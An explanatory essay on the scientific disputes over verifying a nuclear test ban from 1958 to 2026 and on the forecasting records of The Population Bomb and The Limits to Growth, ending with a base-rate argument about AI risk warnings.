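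On some subjects the conference worked much as Eisenhower had hoped. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, the Soviets first overstated how far away stations could pick up the sound of an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges, and the Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes. With hundreds of data points, scientists from rival governments could settle a question in a day or two, but for underground explosions they had data from only one test, Rainier.

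The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to 1 kt or more would take about 650 posts, if five posts had to record a clear first movement from each event. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events of 5 kt or more, but only a small share of those around 1 kt. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events above 5 kt, which the Soviets put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

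Both sides accepted Penney's network and reported that a "workable and effective control system" was feasible, within stated limits. But the experts had reduced the number of posts mainly by raising the smallest yield they aimed to detect from 1 kt to 5 kt. They could use seismology to work out how many stations each target required, but not to decide whether secret tests of 3 kt were tolerable. The experts also left open who would order inspections. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, while the Soviets wanted a veto.

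### New data and a way to cheat

The three nuclear powers rushed to carry out tests before treaty negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. Hardtack II, the American series in Nevada, gave seismologists their first new underground data since Rainier. Barth counts 37 tests, seven of them underground, and says that five produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count eight underground tests and say that only two, Blanca and Logan, produced data good enough to judge the monitoring system. They put the yield of Blanca, the largest, at 19 kt, while Barth puts it at 22 kt. On either count, seismologists now had data from a handful of explosions instead of one, all in Nevada.

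The new signals were about 60% of the size Rainier had led people to expect, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, the record of a meeting on 30 December 1958. First movements were also harder to read. A working group of American seismologists concluded that what the Geneva experts had said about 5 kt applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". If so, a country could test a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, about 15 kt, with a fair chance that nobody could tell it from an earthquake.

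American officials knew this evidence was weak. The working group called its data inadequate, and Fisk warned that further tests could raise or lower the estimate. The officials agreed to show the results to the Soviet delegation before announcing them, to avoid casting doubt on American motives, but the Soviets refused for months to consider them.

In 1959, Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, gave Congress the most alarming estimate of how many earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5 kt explosion. He put the number at 700 to 3,000, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. The Geneva experts had expected between 20 and 100.

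At Teller's suggestion, physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, had worked out how a country could cheat on a ban by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out strong waves. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the waves are much weaker. Albert Latter, one of the physicists, calculated that decoupling could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300. At that limit, a 300 kt bomb, with 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would look like a 1 kt explosion.

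Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, asked a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner to look at both problems. The panel reported in March 1959 that decoupling would probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the rock. It also thought better equipment could restore much of the lost ability to detect and identify tests. With 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, first movements would be easier to read, and unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake zones could identify 98% of 1 kt events.

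Later experiments showed that Latter was right that decoupling existed but had overestimated its size by at least a factor of four, while the panel had underestimated it. American chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported his theory but gave a reduction factor below his estimate of 300. The United States later fired a nuclear device in a Mississippi salt dome to study the effect. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 review by the US National Academies of Sciences that put the largest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in salt, and the likely reduction in harder rock at 20 to 40.

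These factors do not account for the difficulty of digging the cavity. In 1962 American engineers planned one for a 0.1 kt test and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting the cavity, even though they were not trying to hide the work.

### Two readings of the same explosions

In November 1959 the governments sent seismologists and physicists back to Geneva as Technical Working Group 2. Yevgeny Fedorov, the Soviet chairman, treated the 1958 report as binding and the Hardtack II results as mere opinion. Barth, who used the verbatim records, found that every scientist's technical position matched his nationality. For example, no Soviet scientist would defend the seismograph the Americans had used, and no American would criticise it.

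The most consequential argument was about which readings to count. A layer of the upper mantle bends seismic waves away from stations between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 km from their source, so signals there are weak. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko excluded readings from this "shadow zone" and from two Californian stations that gave unusually low values. The Americans kept all the readings, so they gave the Blanca test a magnitude of 4.8, while the Soviets gave it 5.1.

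Both choices had some justification. Scientists often exclude readings with a known physical bias, but they are also right to be suspicious when someone removes inconvenient points after seeing the results. The American statistician John Tukey told Riznichenko that almost any other statistician would look at such a procedure "in a very peculiar way".

Each side then fitted a formula for magnitude (M) against yield (Y, in kilotons). Barth gives them as:

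- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 20 kt explosion, log Y is 1.30, so the American formula gives 4.95 and the Soviet one 5.07, a difference of only 0.12. At 1 kt, log Y is zero, so the formulas give 3.65 and 4.2, a difference of 0.55. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about small explosions, which a country trying to cheat would choose. The Soviets had also left the smaller explosions out of their fit, so their figure for 1 kt was an extrapolation.

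A gap of 0.55 in magnitude means the Soviets expected waves about 3.5 times as large from the same 1 kt test. They could therefore ignore many small earthquakes that the Americans would have to check. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1 kt explosion. The Americans now raised this estimate to 25,000, or about 68 a day. The Soviets lowered it to 7,400 and then to 3,000, or about eight a day.

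The formulas explain only part of this difference. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each whole step down in magnitude, so a gap of 0.55 should multiply the number by about 3.5, but the two counts differ by a factor of more than eight. The rest presumably came from other disagreements, such as which of three magnitude scales to use and how many earthquakes occur at each size. Riznichenko hinted that the Americans had picked the scale that suited them, and Fedorov complained that the talks were turning into "horse-trading".

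Both teams seem to have believed their own arguments. Barth found no sign in the records that the Soviets disbelieved theirs, though they plainly wanted to rescue the 1958 agreement. The Americans had instructions on what to discuss, but none to disagree with the Soviets. Bethe's conduct is good evidence that the Americans were sincere. He wanted a test ban, but he and Latter, who opposed one, together presented the theory of decoupling, which was a serious obstacle to a ban. The theory held that exploding a bomb in a large cavity would muffle its seismic signal. The Soviets replied that a cavity would have no effect or might even strengthen the signal.

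A milder and better explanation is that each side asked a different question where the data left room for judgement. The Americans distrusted the Soviet government and looked for ways monitoring might fail, while the Soviets looked for reasons to keep an agreement they already had. Honest scientists can reach very different conclusions that way, particularly with only five explosions to judge from. The group could not agree on a joint conclusion, so it attached separate American, British and Soviet statements to its report.

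### What magnitude 4.75 meant

To get around the dispute, the United States proposed a treaty in February 1960 that would ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and leave out smaller ones until research had improved. In March the Soviets accepted the threshold, provided that everyone also suspended the smaller tests.

Governments cared about yield, so a limit on magnitude still had to be converted into yield, and the conversion turned out to depend on where the bomb went off. Richards and Zavales believe that Romney was using m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, which they take from a 1960 symposium, rather than the formula Barth gives. Solving it for a magnitude of 4.75 gives log Y = 1.5 × (4.75 − 3.9) = 1.275, or about 19 kt. They compare this formula with ones that seismologists derived decades later from many more explosions.

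| Formula | Magnitude at 1 kt | Magnitude at 20 kt | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1959 (Barth): 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | 4.95 | about 13 kt |
| Soviet, 1959 (Barth): 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | 4.20 | 5.07 | about 7 kt |
| US, 1960 (Richards and Zavales): 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | 3.90 | 4.77 | about 19 kt |
| Nevada, published 1981 (Richards and Zavales): 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 3.92 | 4.97 | about 10 kt |
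| Kazakhstan, published 1992 (Richards and Zavales): 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.45 | 5.43 | about 2.5 kt |

The threshold would have been about 10 kt in Nevada and 2.5 kt at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, not the 19 or 20 kt that American officials believed. The Soviets had agreed to a limit that would have been about four times as strict for them as for the Americans. The yields differ because some rock turns more of an explosion's energy into seismic waves, and because waves fade faster under some regions than others.

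An early clue came in March 1960, when the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan. They reported a signal as strong as a 5 kt nuclear explosion would have made under Rainier's conditions. Latter said he did not accept the report because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Later knowledge suggests that it was about right, so by withholding the details the Soviets lost useful evidence for their own case.

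In December 1961, the American test Gnome, a 3 kt explosion in New Mexican salt, produced larger signals than the 5 kt Logan test had in Nevada. But Gnome also supported the pessimists' case. Seismologists using the ordinary methods placed it about 130 km underground, when its real depth was about 350 metres. The inspection rules that the Soviets had proposed would have counted an event at 130 km as an earthquake.

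### Which side was closer

For a 1 kt explosion in Nevada, the later formula gives a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two sides' 1959 estimates. The comparison is rough because magnitude scales have changed, but it suggests that neither estimate was clearly more accurate. In Kazakhstan, the signals were stronger than even the Soviets had predicted, though they could hardly have known this because they had not yet tested a nuclear device underground there.

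The American estimate of how many earthquakes would be mistaken for tests was badly wrong. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that seismologists could not tell from a 5 kt explosion was approximately zero a year. Romney had estimated 100 to 500. He was right to give a range, but even the low end was far too high.

Several errors pushed Romney's estimate in the same direction, so their effects compounded. He thought about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He expected Penney's network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but 3 to 3.5 would have been more accurate. His formula also made explosions look weaker than they were.

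The largest improvement came from comparing P-waves with surface waves, which spread along the ground. Neither delegation had used this method. Underground explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes with P-waves of the same size. In measurements published in 1963, most earthquakes made surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from comparable explosions. Seismologists could therefore tell bombs from earthquakes without relying on the first movement.

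Much of this progress came from funding that the Berkner panel had recommended. American spending on basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year, and the panel asked for $18 million. The government provided the money and built a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Nobody ever built the Geneva network, but Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963.

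### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, before the negotiators had reached an agreement or the science had improved, and the United States followed. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments tried again to agree on a ban, and the main dispute narrowed to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. By early 1963, Khrushchev was offering three visits and the United States wanted seven.

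Neither number in this dispute, three or seven, was a seismologist's finding. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the dispute to explain an argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Experts can estimate how often a monitoring system will miss a test or raise a false alarm, but whether that makes the system "adequate" depends on how much risk a government will accept, which no measurement can settle.

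American researchers estimated in 1962 that about 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more would occur in the Soviet Union each year. Three inspections a year would cover 20% to 30% of them, and seven would cover 47% to 70%. Seismologists could calculate those odds, but whether a one-in-four chance of a visit would deter Khrushchev was a judgement about him, and whether the United States could live with the remaining risk depended on what else it feared. An inspection would not guarantee proof either, because inspectors might have to drill hundreds of feet to find debris.

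Some of Eisenhower's advisers had anticipated this problem. In their paper for the December 1958 meeting, the science advisers wrote that nobody could judge the deterrent effect of inspections "on technical grounds alone". They set out several possible thresholds, with the risk and benefit of each, and left the choice to officials. The scientists at Geneva seldom separated technical assessment from policy choice so clearly.

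Officials disagreed about how reliable verification had to be. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect system that discouraged cheating, while conservative Republican senators demanded an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, thought having no treaty was riskier than having one the Soviets might break. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five.

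Inspections also had purposes that had little to do with earthquakes. Eisenhower liked the idea of opening Soviet society to outside observers, which was largely what Khrushchev feared. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". He dismissed the Western scientists who favoured inspection as employees of governments that wanted to send in spies. Better data could not have answered that charge, because it concerned the scientists' employers.

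A full ban might have failed even if the scientists had agreed. The American military chiefs wanted to keep testing for its own sake, and Kennedy probably lacked the votes in the Senate even if he and Khrushchev had settled on a number of inspections. Richards and Zavales think the perceived weakness of seismic monitoring did a great deal to prevent a ban. The pessimistic estimates did give opponents a respectable argument, but it is hard to say how much more they did.

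The governments settled for banning only the tests they could already monitor. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. It included no inspections or monitoring system. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

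### Testing the network before the treaty

Scientists from different countries eventually built a monitoring system together. The Group of Scientific Experts, attached to the disarmament talks in Geneva, spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. One design for a trial in 1995 combined about 20 groups of seismometers with 30 single stations. Its designers expected it to detect events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 across much of Eurasia and North America, with far fewer posts than Penney had wanted.

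In 1959, Technical Working Group 2 had a few weeks to argue over data that one side had collected on its own territory with its own instruments, while treaty positions depended on the result. The later group could try out shared methods years before anyone had to sign anything. Daley, who is interested in the later group as a model for verifying limits on AI, warns that it took twenty years and had established arms control institutions to work within. The two groups also worked in very different times, and the end of the Cold War surely helped the later one.

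The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it is still not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not, including the United States and China. Its monitoring system works anyway, run from Vienna by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). Of the 337 planned facilities, 307 are certified.

### The Lop Nur dispute of 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide it. The test allegedly took place at Lop Nur, China's old test site. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would do so.

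The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its system had detected no event that day "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". It added that the system can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) publicised the reply as support for China's denial.

On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details of a magnitude 2.75 signal near Lop Nur. The CTBTO (2026) then said that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and it could not tell from this data what had caused them. This is compatible with its earlier statement, since a signal too small to identify does not look like a nuclear test. But anyone who had read only the earlier statement could reasonably have thought that the instruments had recorded nothing. Osugi (2026)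 says in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that it remains unclear why the organisation waited to mention the events. It would have been safer to report them at once and explain what could not be concluded from them.

Independent experts could not settle whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves of the kind an explosion makes, but warned that small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez) compared images of the site's northern tunnels from March and June 2020 and found no significant change, though a test could have happened elsewhere on the site. Osugi adds that the estimated locations of the events were more than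 100 km from the test site and that nobody has announced finding radioactive traces.

Converting magnitude to yield is still a problem. If the formulas in the table are extrapolated far below the size of the explosions they were based on, a magnitude of 2.75 means about 5 tonnes in Kazakhstan and about 36 tonnes in Nevada. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes. If China had decoupled a test in hard rock, which would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield could have been 60 to 600 tonnes. In salt, with a factor of 70, it could have been about 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Experts disagree about which case applies. Liang notes that China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock, while Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as a salt lake with suitable geology.

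So the seismic record fits both a small earthquake and a hidden test of several hundred tonnes. The American government may have other evidence, but Yeaw would not say so when NPR asked him, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Without that evidence, outsiders have to decide how far to trust officials who have said they want to resume testing. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that on 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what a decoupled test looks like, which may help with interpreting the next suspicious signal.

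In both of its replies about the 2020 events, the CTBTO pointed to the checks the treaty provides. These include on-site inspections, but no country can request one until the treaty is in force.

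## Did The Population Bomb and The Limits to Growth get the future wrong?

*The Population Bomb* (1968) deserves its reputation for predicting a catastrophe that never came, because its author, the biologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted famines by specific dates that passed without them. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) has the same reputation, but it mostly described what a computer model did under different assumptions, and the decline in its best-known run falls in this century.

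### The famines Ehrlich expected

Ehrlich studied butterflies at Stanford University. He and his wife Anne wrote *The Population Bomb* in the months after a visit to Delhi in 1966, according to Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026). The book sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared over 20 times on the late-night television programme *The Tonight Show*, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*.

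Ehrlich declared on the first page of *The Population Bomb* (1968) that the battle to feed humanity was over and that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes governments began. Later in the book he was slightly more careful. He wrote that optimists thought the existing level of misery might last another two decades, while pessimists expected massive famines by the early 1980s at the latest. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) quotes a 1967 article in which he had put the famines between 1970 and 1985.

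| Claim in the book | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Famines killed a few million people in the decade, on most estimates |
| Nothing can prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate | The rate fell from about 12 or 13 deaths per 1,000 people a year to below 8 by 2019 |
| India's grain harvest, at 93 to 95 million tonnes, has probably reached its maximum for the next two or three years (Louis Bean, whom Ehrlich quotes) | India harvested about 108 million tonnes in 1970–71 |
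| India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 (Raymond Ewell, whom Ehrlich quotes) | India added somewhat fewer than 200 million people and largely stopped depending on imported grain |

Terrible famines did occur, including in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia. But they were far smaller than Ehrlich had forecast, and a global food shortage did not cause them. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Bangladesh had more grain per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the surrounding years. Labourers starved because they had lost their wages to floods and prices had risen. Worldwide, the food supply grew from roughly 2,300 calories per person a day in the late 1960s to more than 2,900, although the population more than doubled.

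Ehrlich knew about the new wheat and rice varieties that were responsible for much of this. He called them "hopeful signs" and said it was too early to judge their potential. That was reasonable in 1968, but it does not fit with a flat statement that famine was coming regardless.

Ehrlich usually replied that critics confused scenarios with predictions, which is partly right. The book contains three imaginary futures, involving nuclear war, plague and a fictional pope, which he labelled "just possibilities, not predictions", so it is unfair to quote them as failed forecasts. But the famine forecast appears outside the scenarios, in the prologue and again in the chapter on food. In 2009 the Ehrlichs wrote that the book's worst flaw may have been that it was "much too optimistic about the future", since it had said little about dangers such as climate change. They may be right about those dangers,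 but the food forecast would still be wrong.

Ehrlich forecast a steep rise in deaths from starvation. He cited an estimate of 3.5 million a year and called it "a mere handful" beside what was coming. Some defend his forecast by pointing to the very large number of people who have died of chronic hunger since 1968. But that total doesn't show a rise, because even at a constant 3.5 million a year, deaths would pass 100 million within 29 years.

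Ehrlich kept his standing with other scientists despite the failure. Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) describes a career full of prestigious awards. He received one of them, the Crafoord Prize, in 1990, the same year he publicly lost a bet about the future.

### Five metals, ten years

The economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to back his views with money. Simon believed that a shortage raises prices, and that high prices lead people to use less, recycle, look for new supplies and invent substitutes, until the material is cheaper than before. He let Ehrlich choose the raw materials and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the decade from September 1980 to September 1990.

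On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?*, an analysis sympathetic to Simon, finds that prices fell by 36% after adjusting for inflation. The $576 cheque matches that figure, but it looks like a 58% fall because it is in 1990 dollars and the original $1,000 is in 1980 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so $1,000 in 1980 was worth about $1,580 in 1990, and $576 is 36% of that.

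Several researchers have since rerun the bet over other periods, with different results.

| Analysis | Price measure | Periods | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | After inflation | 98 ten-year periods, 1900–2007 | 38.8% |
| Kiel and colleagues | After inflation | 83 periods of 25 years, 1900–2007 | 41.0% |
| Human Progress | Hours of work needed to buy the metals | 110 ten-year periods, 1900–2019 | 54.2% |
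| Human Progress | Same, leaving out wartime | 73 ten-year periods | 69.9% |

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) concluded in *Luck or Skill?* that Simon had been lucky, because the decade from 1980 to 1990 was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side. But the ten-year periods they compared overlap heavily, and 108 years contain only ten separate decades. Human Progress divided prices by wages, which helps Simon because wages have risen much faster than consumer prices. It also left out years of war, because the original contract was void if the United States was at war when the contract ended. Emmett and Grabowski (2022) found in *Better lucky than good* that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his basket carefully.

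Simon and Ehrlich were arguing about the long run, so a ten-year bet was a poor test. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) found that the metals' inflation-adjusted prices were not much different from those in 1900, although the world now produces about 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This is better evidence for Simon than the result of the bet, but it does not show that supplies are unlimited. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another, not how much is left in total.

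Ehrlich said the bet didn't "mean anything". In a column by Donella Meadows, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports that all is well as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich would presumably have given more weight to a win, but the bet did leave out food, the subject of his most famous forecast, and most environmental damage. He later helped propose a second bet on 15 trends between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide, temperature and the number of species. According to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026), Simon refused because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare.

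### How World3 works

Donella Meadows was the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, which she wrote with Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. The Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, officials and scientists, had commissioned the study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team built World3, a computer model that simulates the population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources of the world as a single unit from 1900 to 2100.

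World3 consists of stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, like the water in a bath, and flows fill or drain it. Simplified, three of the model's rules are:

- Next year's population = this year's population + births − deaths
- Next year's industrial capital = this year's capital + investment − worn-out capital
- Next year's resources = this year's resources − (population × use per person)

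The stocks affect each other's flows, which creates feedback. Some feedback speeds up change, as when factories produce output that is used to build more factories. Other feedback slows it down, as when lack of food raises the death rate. The model also has delays. Suppose pollution emissions grow by 3% a year and take 20 years to do their damage. By the time people feel the effects of today's emissions, they are emitting about 80% more (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81). Such delays let the model's population and industry overshoot what the planet can support, and then collapse.

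The best-known result in The Limits to Growth is the "standard run", in which people go on behaving much as they did before 1970. Growth ends because resources take more capital to extract as they run down. Extraction takes 5% of industrial capital while more than 60% of the original stock remains, 20% when 40% remains, and half when 30% remains. Eventually industry has too little left over to replace worn-out machines. Farms that depend on industry for fertiliser and equipment produce less, health services shrink, and deaths rise. In later reconstructions, industrial output per person peaks around 2015 and population around 2030.

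*The Limits to Growth* deliberately left the time scale vague, because the team trusted the general pattern more than the dates. The team also ran the model with different assumptions. With twice the resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse. With early limits on births and industrial growth, the model showed no collapse.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a scenario is a claim about what would happen under certain assumptions. If a passenger warns that the car will hit a wall unless the driver turns, and the driver turns, avoiding the wall doesn't show that the warning was wrong. But a scenario can still be wrong if its assumptions hold and the result doesn't follow. Besides its scenarios, *The Limits to Growth* concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if existing trends continued, which sets a deadline of 2072.

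### The minerals that did not run out

According to a popular story, the book predicted that gold would run out by 1981 and oil by 1992. These dates come from adding 1972 to numbers in a table. For each resource, the team gave the known reserves in years of supply at current use (s), then worked out how long they would last if use grew at a constant rate (r):

years = ln(1 + r × s) / r

Copper reserves would last 36 years at current use. If use grew by 4.6% a year, they would last ln(1 + 0.046 × 36) / 0.046, or about 21 years. The table also included a figure for five times the known reserves, which was 48 years for copper.

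The team were showing how quickly exponential growth uses up a fixed supply, and did not expect the known reserves to be all there was. Reserves are the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so reserves grow when companies explore or prices rise. World3 started with enough resources to last about 250 years at 1970 rates of use.

Critics do have a point about the method. The table's numbers were illustrations, but they were calculated as if nobody would adapt. Even with five times the known reserves, the table implied that gold would last until 2001, copper until 2020 and oil until 2022. Those dates have passed too, and none of the three has run out. Oil use grew more slowly than assumed, and companies kept finding more oil.

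### Testing the model

Economists made much the same complaint about the models themselves. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), William Nordhaus argued that Jay Forrester, the engineer who built World3's simpler predecessor, had not tested his assumptions against data, had left out technical progress and prices, and had ignored evidence that people have fewer children as they get richer. The last criticism applies less to World3, in which richer families want fewer children.

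A group at the University of Sussex worked directly on World3 and reported in *Models of Doom* (1973) that steady improvements of one or two per cent a year in finding resources, recycling and controlling pollution could put off the collapse indefinitely. The Meadows team replied that endless exponential progress was also an assumption. Both were right, so the outcome depended on how fast technology would improve over the next century, which nobody in 1973 could measure.

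Later researchers compared the model with what had happened. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that the standard run had matched 30 years of data better than two more hopeful scenarios. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found a closer fit with two scenarios other than the standard run: one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data. Their version still overshot and collapsed, with most of the peaks a few years later than in the standard run.

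These studies are much weaker evidence of a coming collapse than news reports often suggest. The scenarios look similar during growth and differ mainly after the turning point, where there is little or no data. A model with no limits could also have matched several decades of growth. World3's "resources" and "pollution" do not correspond to anything statisticians measure, so the researchers had to choose stand-ins such as fossil fuels and carbon dioxide. Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model to fit the data, so a close fit was expected, and the collapse in their version still comes from the 1972 equations.

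### Wrong, averted or not yet due

A warning can fail to come true because it was wrong, because people prevented the harm, or because the predicted date has not arrived. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer. Governments heeded the warning and restricted the gases from 1987, and the worst damage never happened. It would be unfair to the chemists to count this as a false alarm.

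Ehrlich's forecast was wrong, and he can't excuse it by saying that his warning led people to prevent the famines. Plant breeders and farmers did prevent some hunger, but the breeders had started their work long before his book came out, and he had written that no crash programme could stop the famines.

*The Limits to Growth* is harder to classify. The standard run's timing now looks wrong, because world output per person has kept rising since 2015, apart from a fall during the pandemic. The run with doubled resources has not reached its turning point. Defenders can fairly say that a prediction has not come true yet only if there is a date after which they would admit it was wrong. For the book's main conclusion, that date is 46 years away, and few readers will wait that long to judge it.

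### "Coercion in a good cause"

Ehrlich ended *The Population Bomb* by considering what would happen if he was wrong. He borrowed from Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because a believer who is wrong loses nothing. He wrote, "If I'm wrong, people will still be better fed, better housed, and happier."

The effects of The Population Bomb depended on whether governments followed Paul Ehrlich's advice. An Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and sent helicopters, doctors and surgical instruments, which he called "coercion in a good cause". He also backed a plan to stop food aid to countries considered beyond saving, probably including India. If the United States had followed that plan, it would have cut off aid to a country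 that was close to feeding itself a decade later.

While Indira Gandhi ruled India by emergency decree from 1975 to 1977, officials sterilised more than eight million people in a single year, many of them under threat or pressure. Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged this programme and China's one-child policy, and that Paul Ehrlich never expressed regret. Dorling also credits The Population Bomb with helping to spread access to contraception and abortion.

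It is hard to establish how much Ehrlich contributed to the coercion. India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and President Johnson was already using food aid to pressure its government before the book appeared. Chandrasekhar had his idea independently of Ehrlich. The book made such policies more respectable among Americans who might have objected, but it did not start them.

The Limits to Growth is linked to China's one-child policy. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the policy partly to Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across European work in the style of the Club of Rome in the 1970s and used similar methods to project China's population. Other scholars think she gives Song too much credit, because Chinese leaders had been pushing births down for most of that decade. Neither book was enough to cause what the Indian and Chinese governments did, but their programmes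 show that acting on a mistaken warning can do enormous harm, which Ehrlich's wager left out.

### The argument against AI warnings

Critics of AI warnings often cite this record. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial, listed his warning alongside Ehrlich's about starvation and one from the climate activist Greta Thunberg. It said his warning would be more concerning if there had not been countless such predictions before.

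The three quotations make different kinds of claims. Ehrlich said people would starve. The Thunberg quotation gives a five-year deadline to stop using fossil fuels but no date for extinction. Coxon reported what other people thought possible. If 2030 passes peacefully, that won't prove those people were wrong to say it "could" happen, although it would be fair to ask how likely they had thought it was.

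In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called AI "the latest in a series of panics". His list of false alarms includes the population bomb, peak oil, and a pundit's warning in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Lewis set that warning against the 7 million deaths officially reported from COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit came much closer than Lewis allowed. Lewis also accepted that nuclear war had posed a real existential threat, so by his own account at least one warning of this kind was justified.

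Lists of failed predictions of doom have a further problem when the subject is extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. This doesn't apply to predictions of famine or shortages, since many people would have survived to record a correct one.

### What a false alarm should change

Still, past false alarms should lower our confidence in new warnings, and a calculation shows how much. Suppose 50 of 1,000 technologies (5%) are catastrophic, and experts warn about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the safe ones. A warning is then three times as likely when the danger is real, but experts give 45 correct warnings and 285 false ones. A technology they warn about therefore has a 45 in 330 chance of being dangerous, or about 14%.

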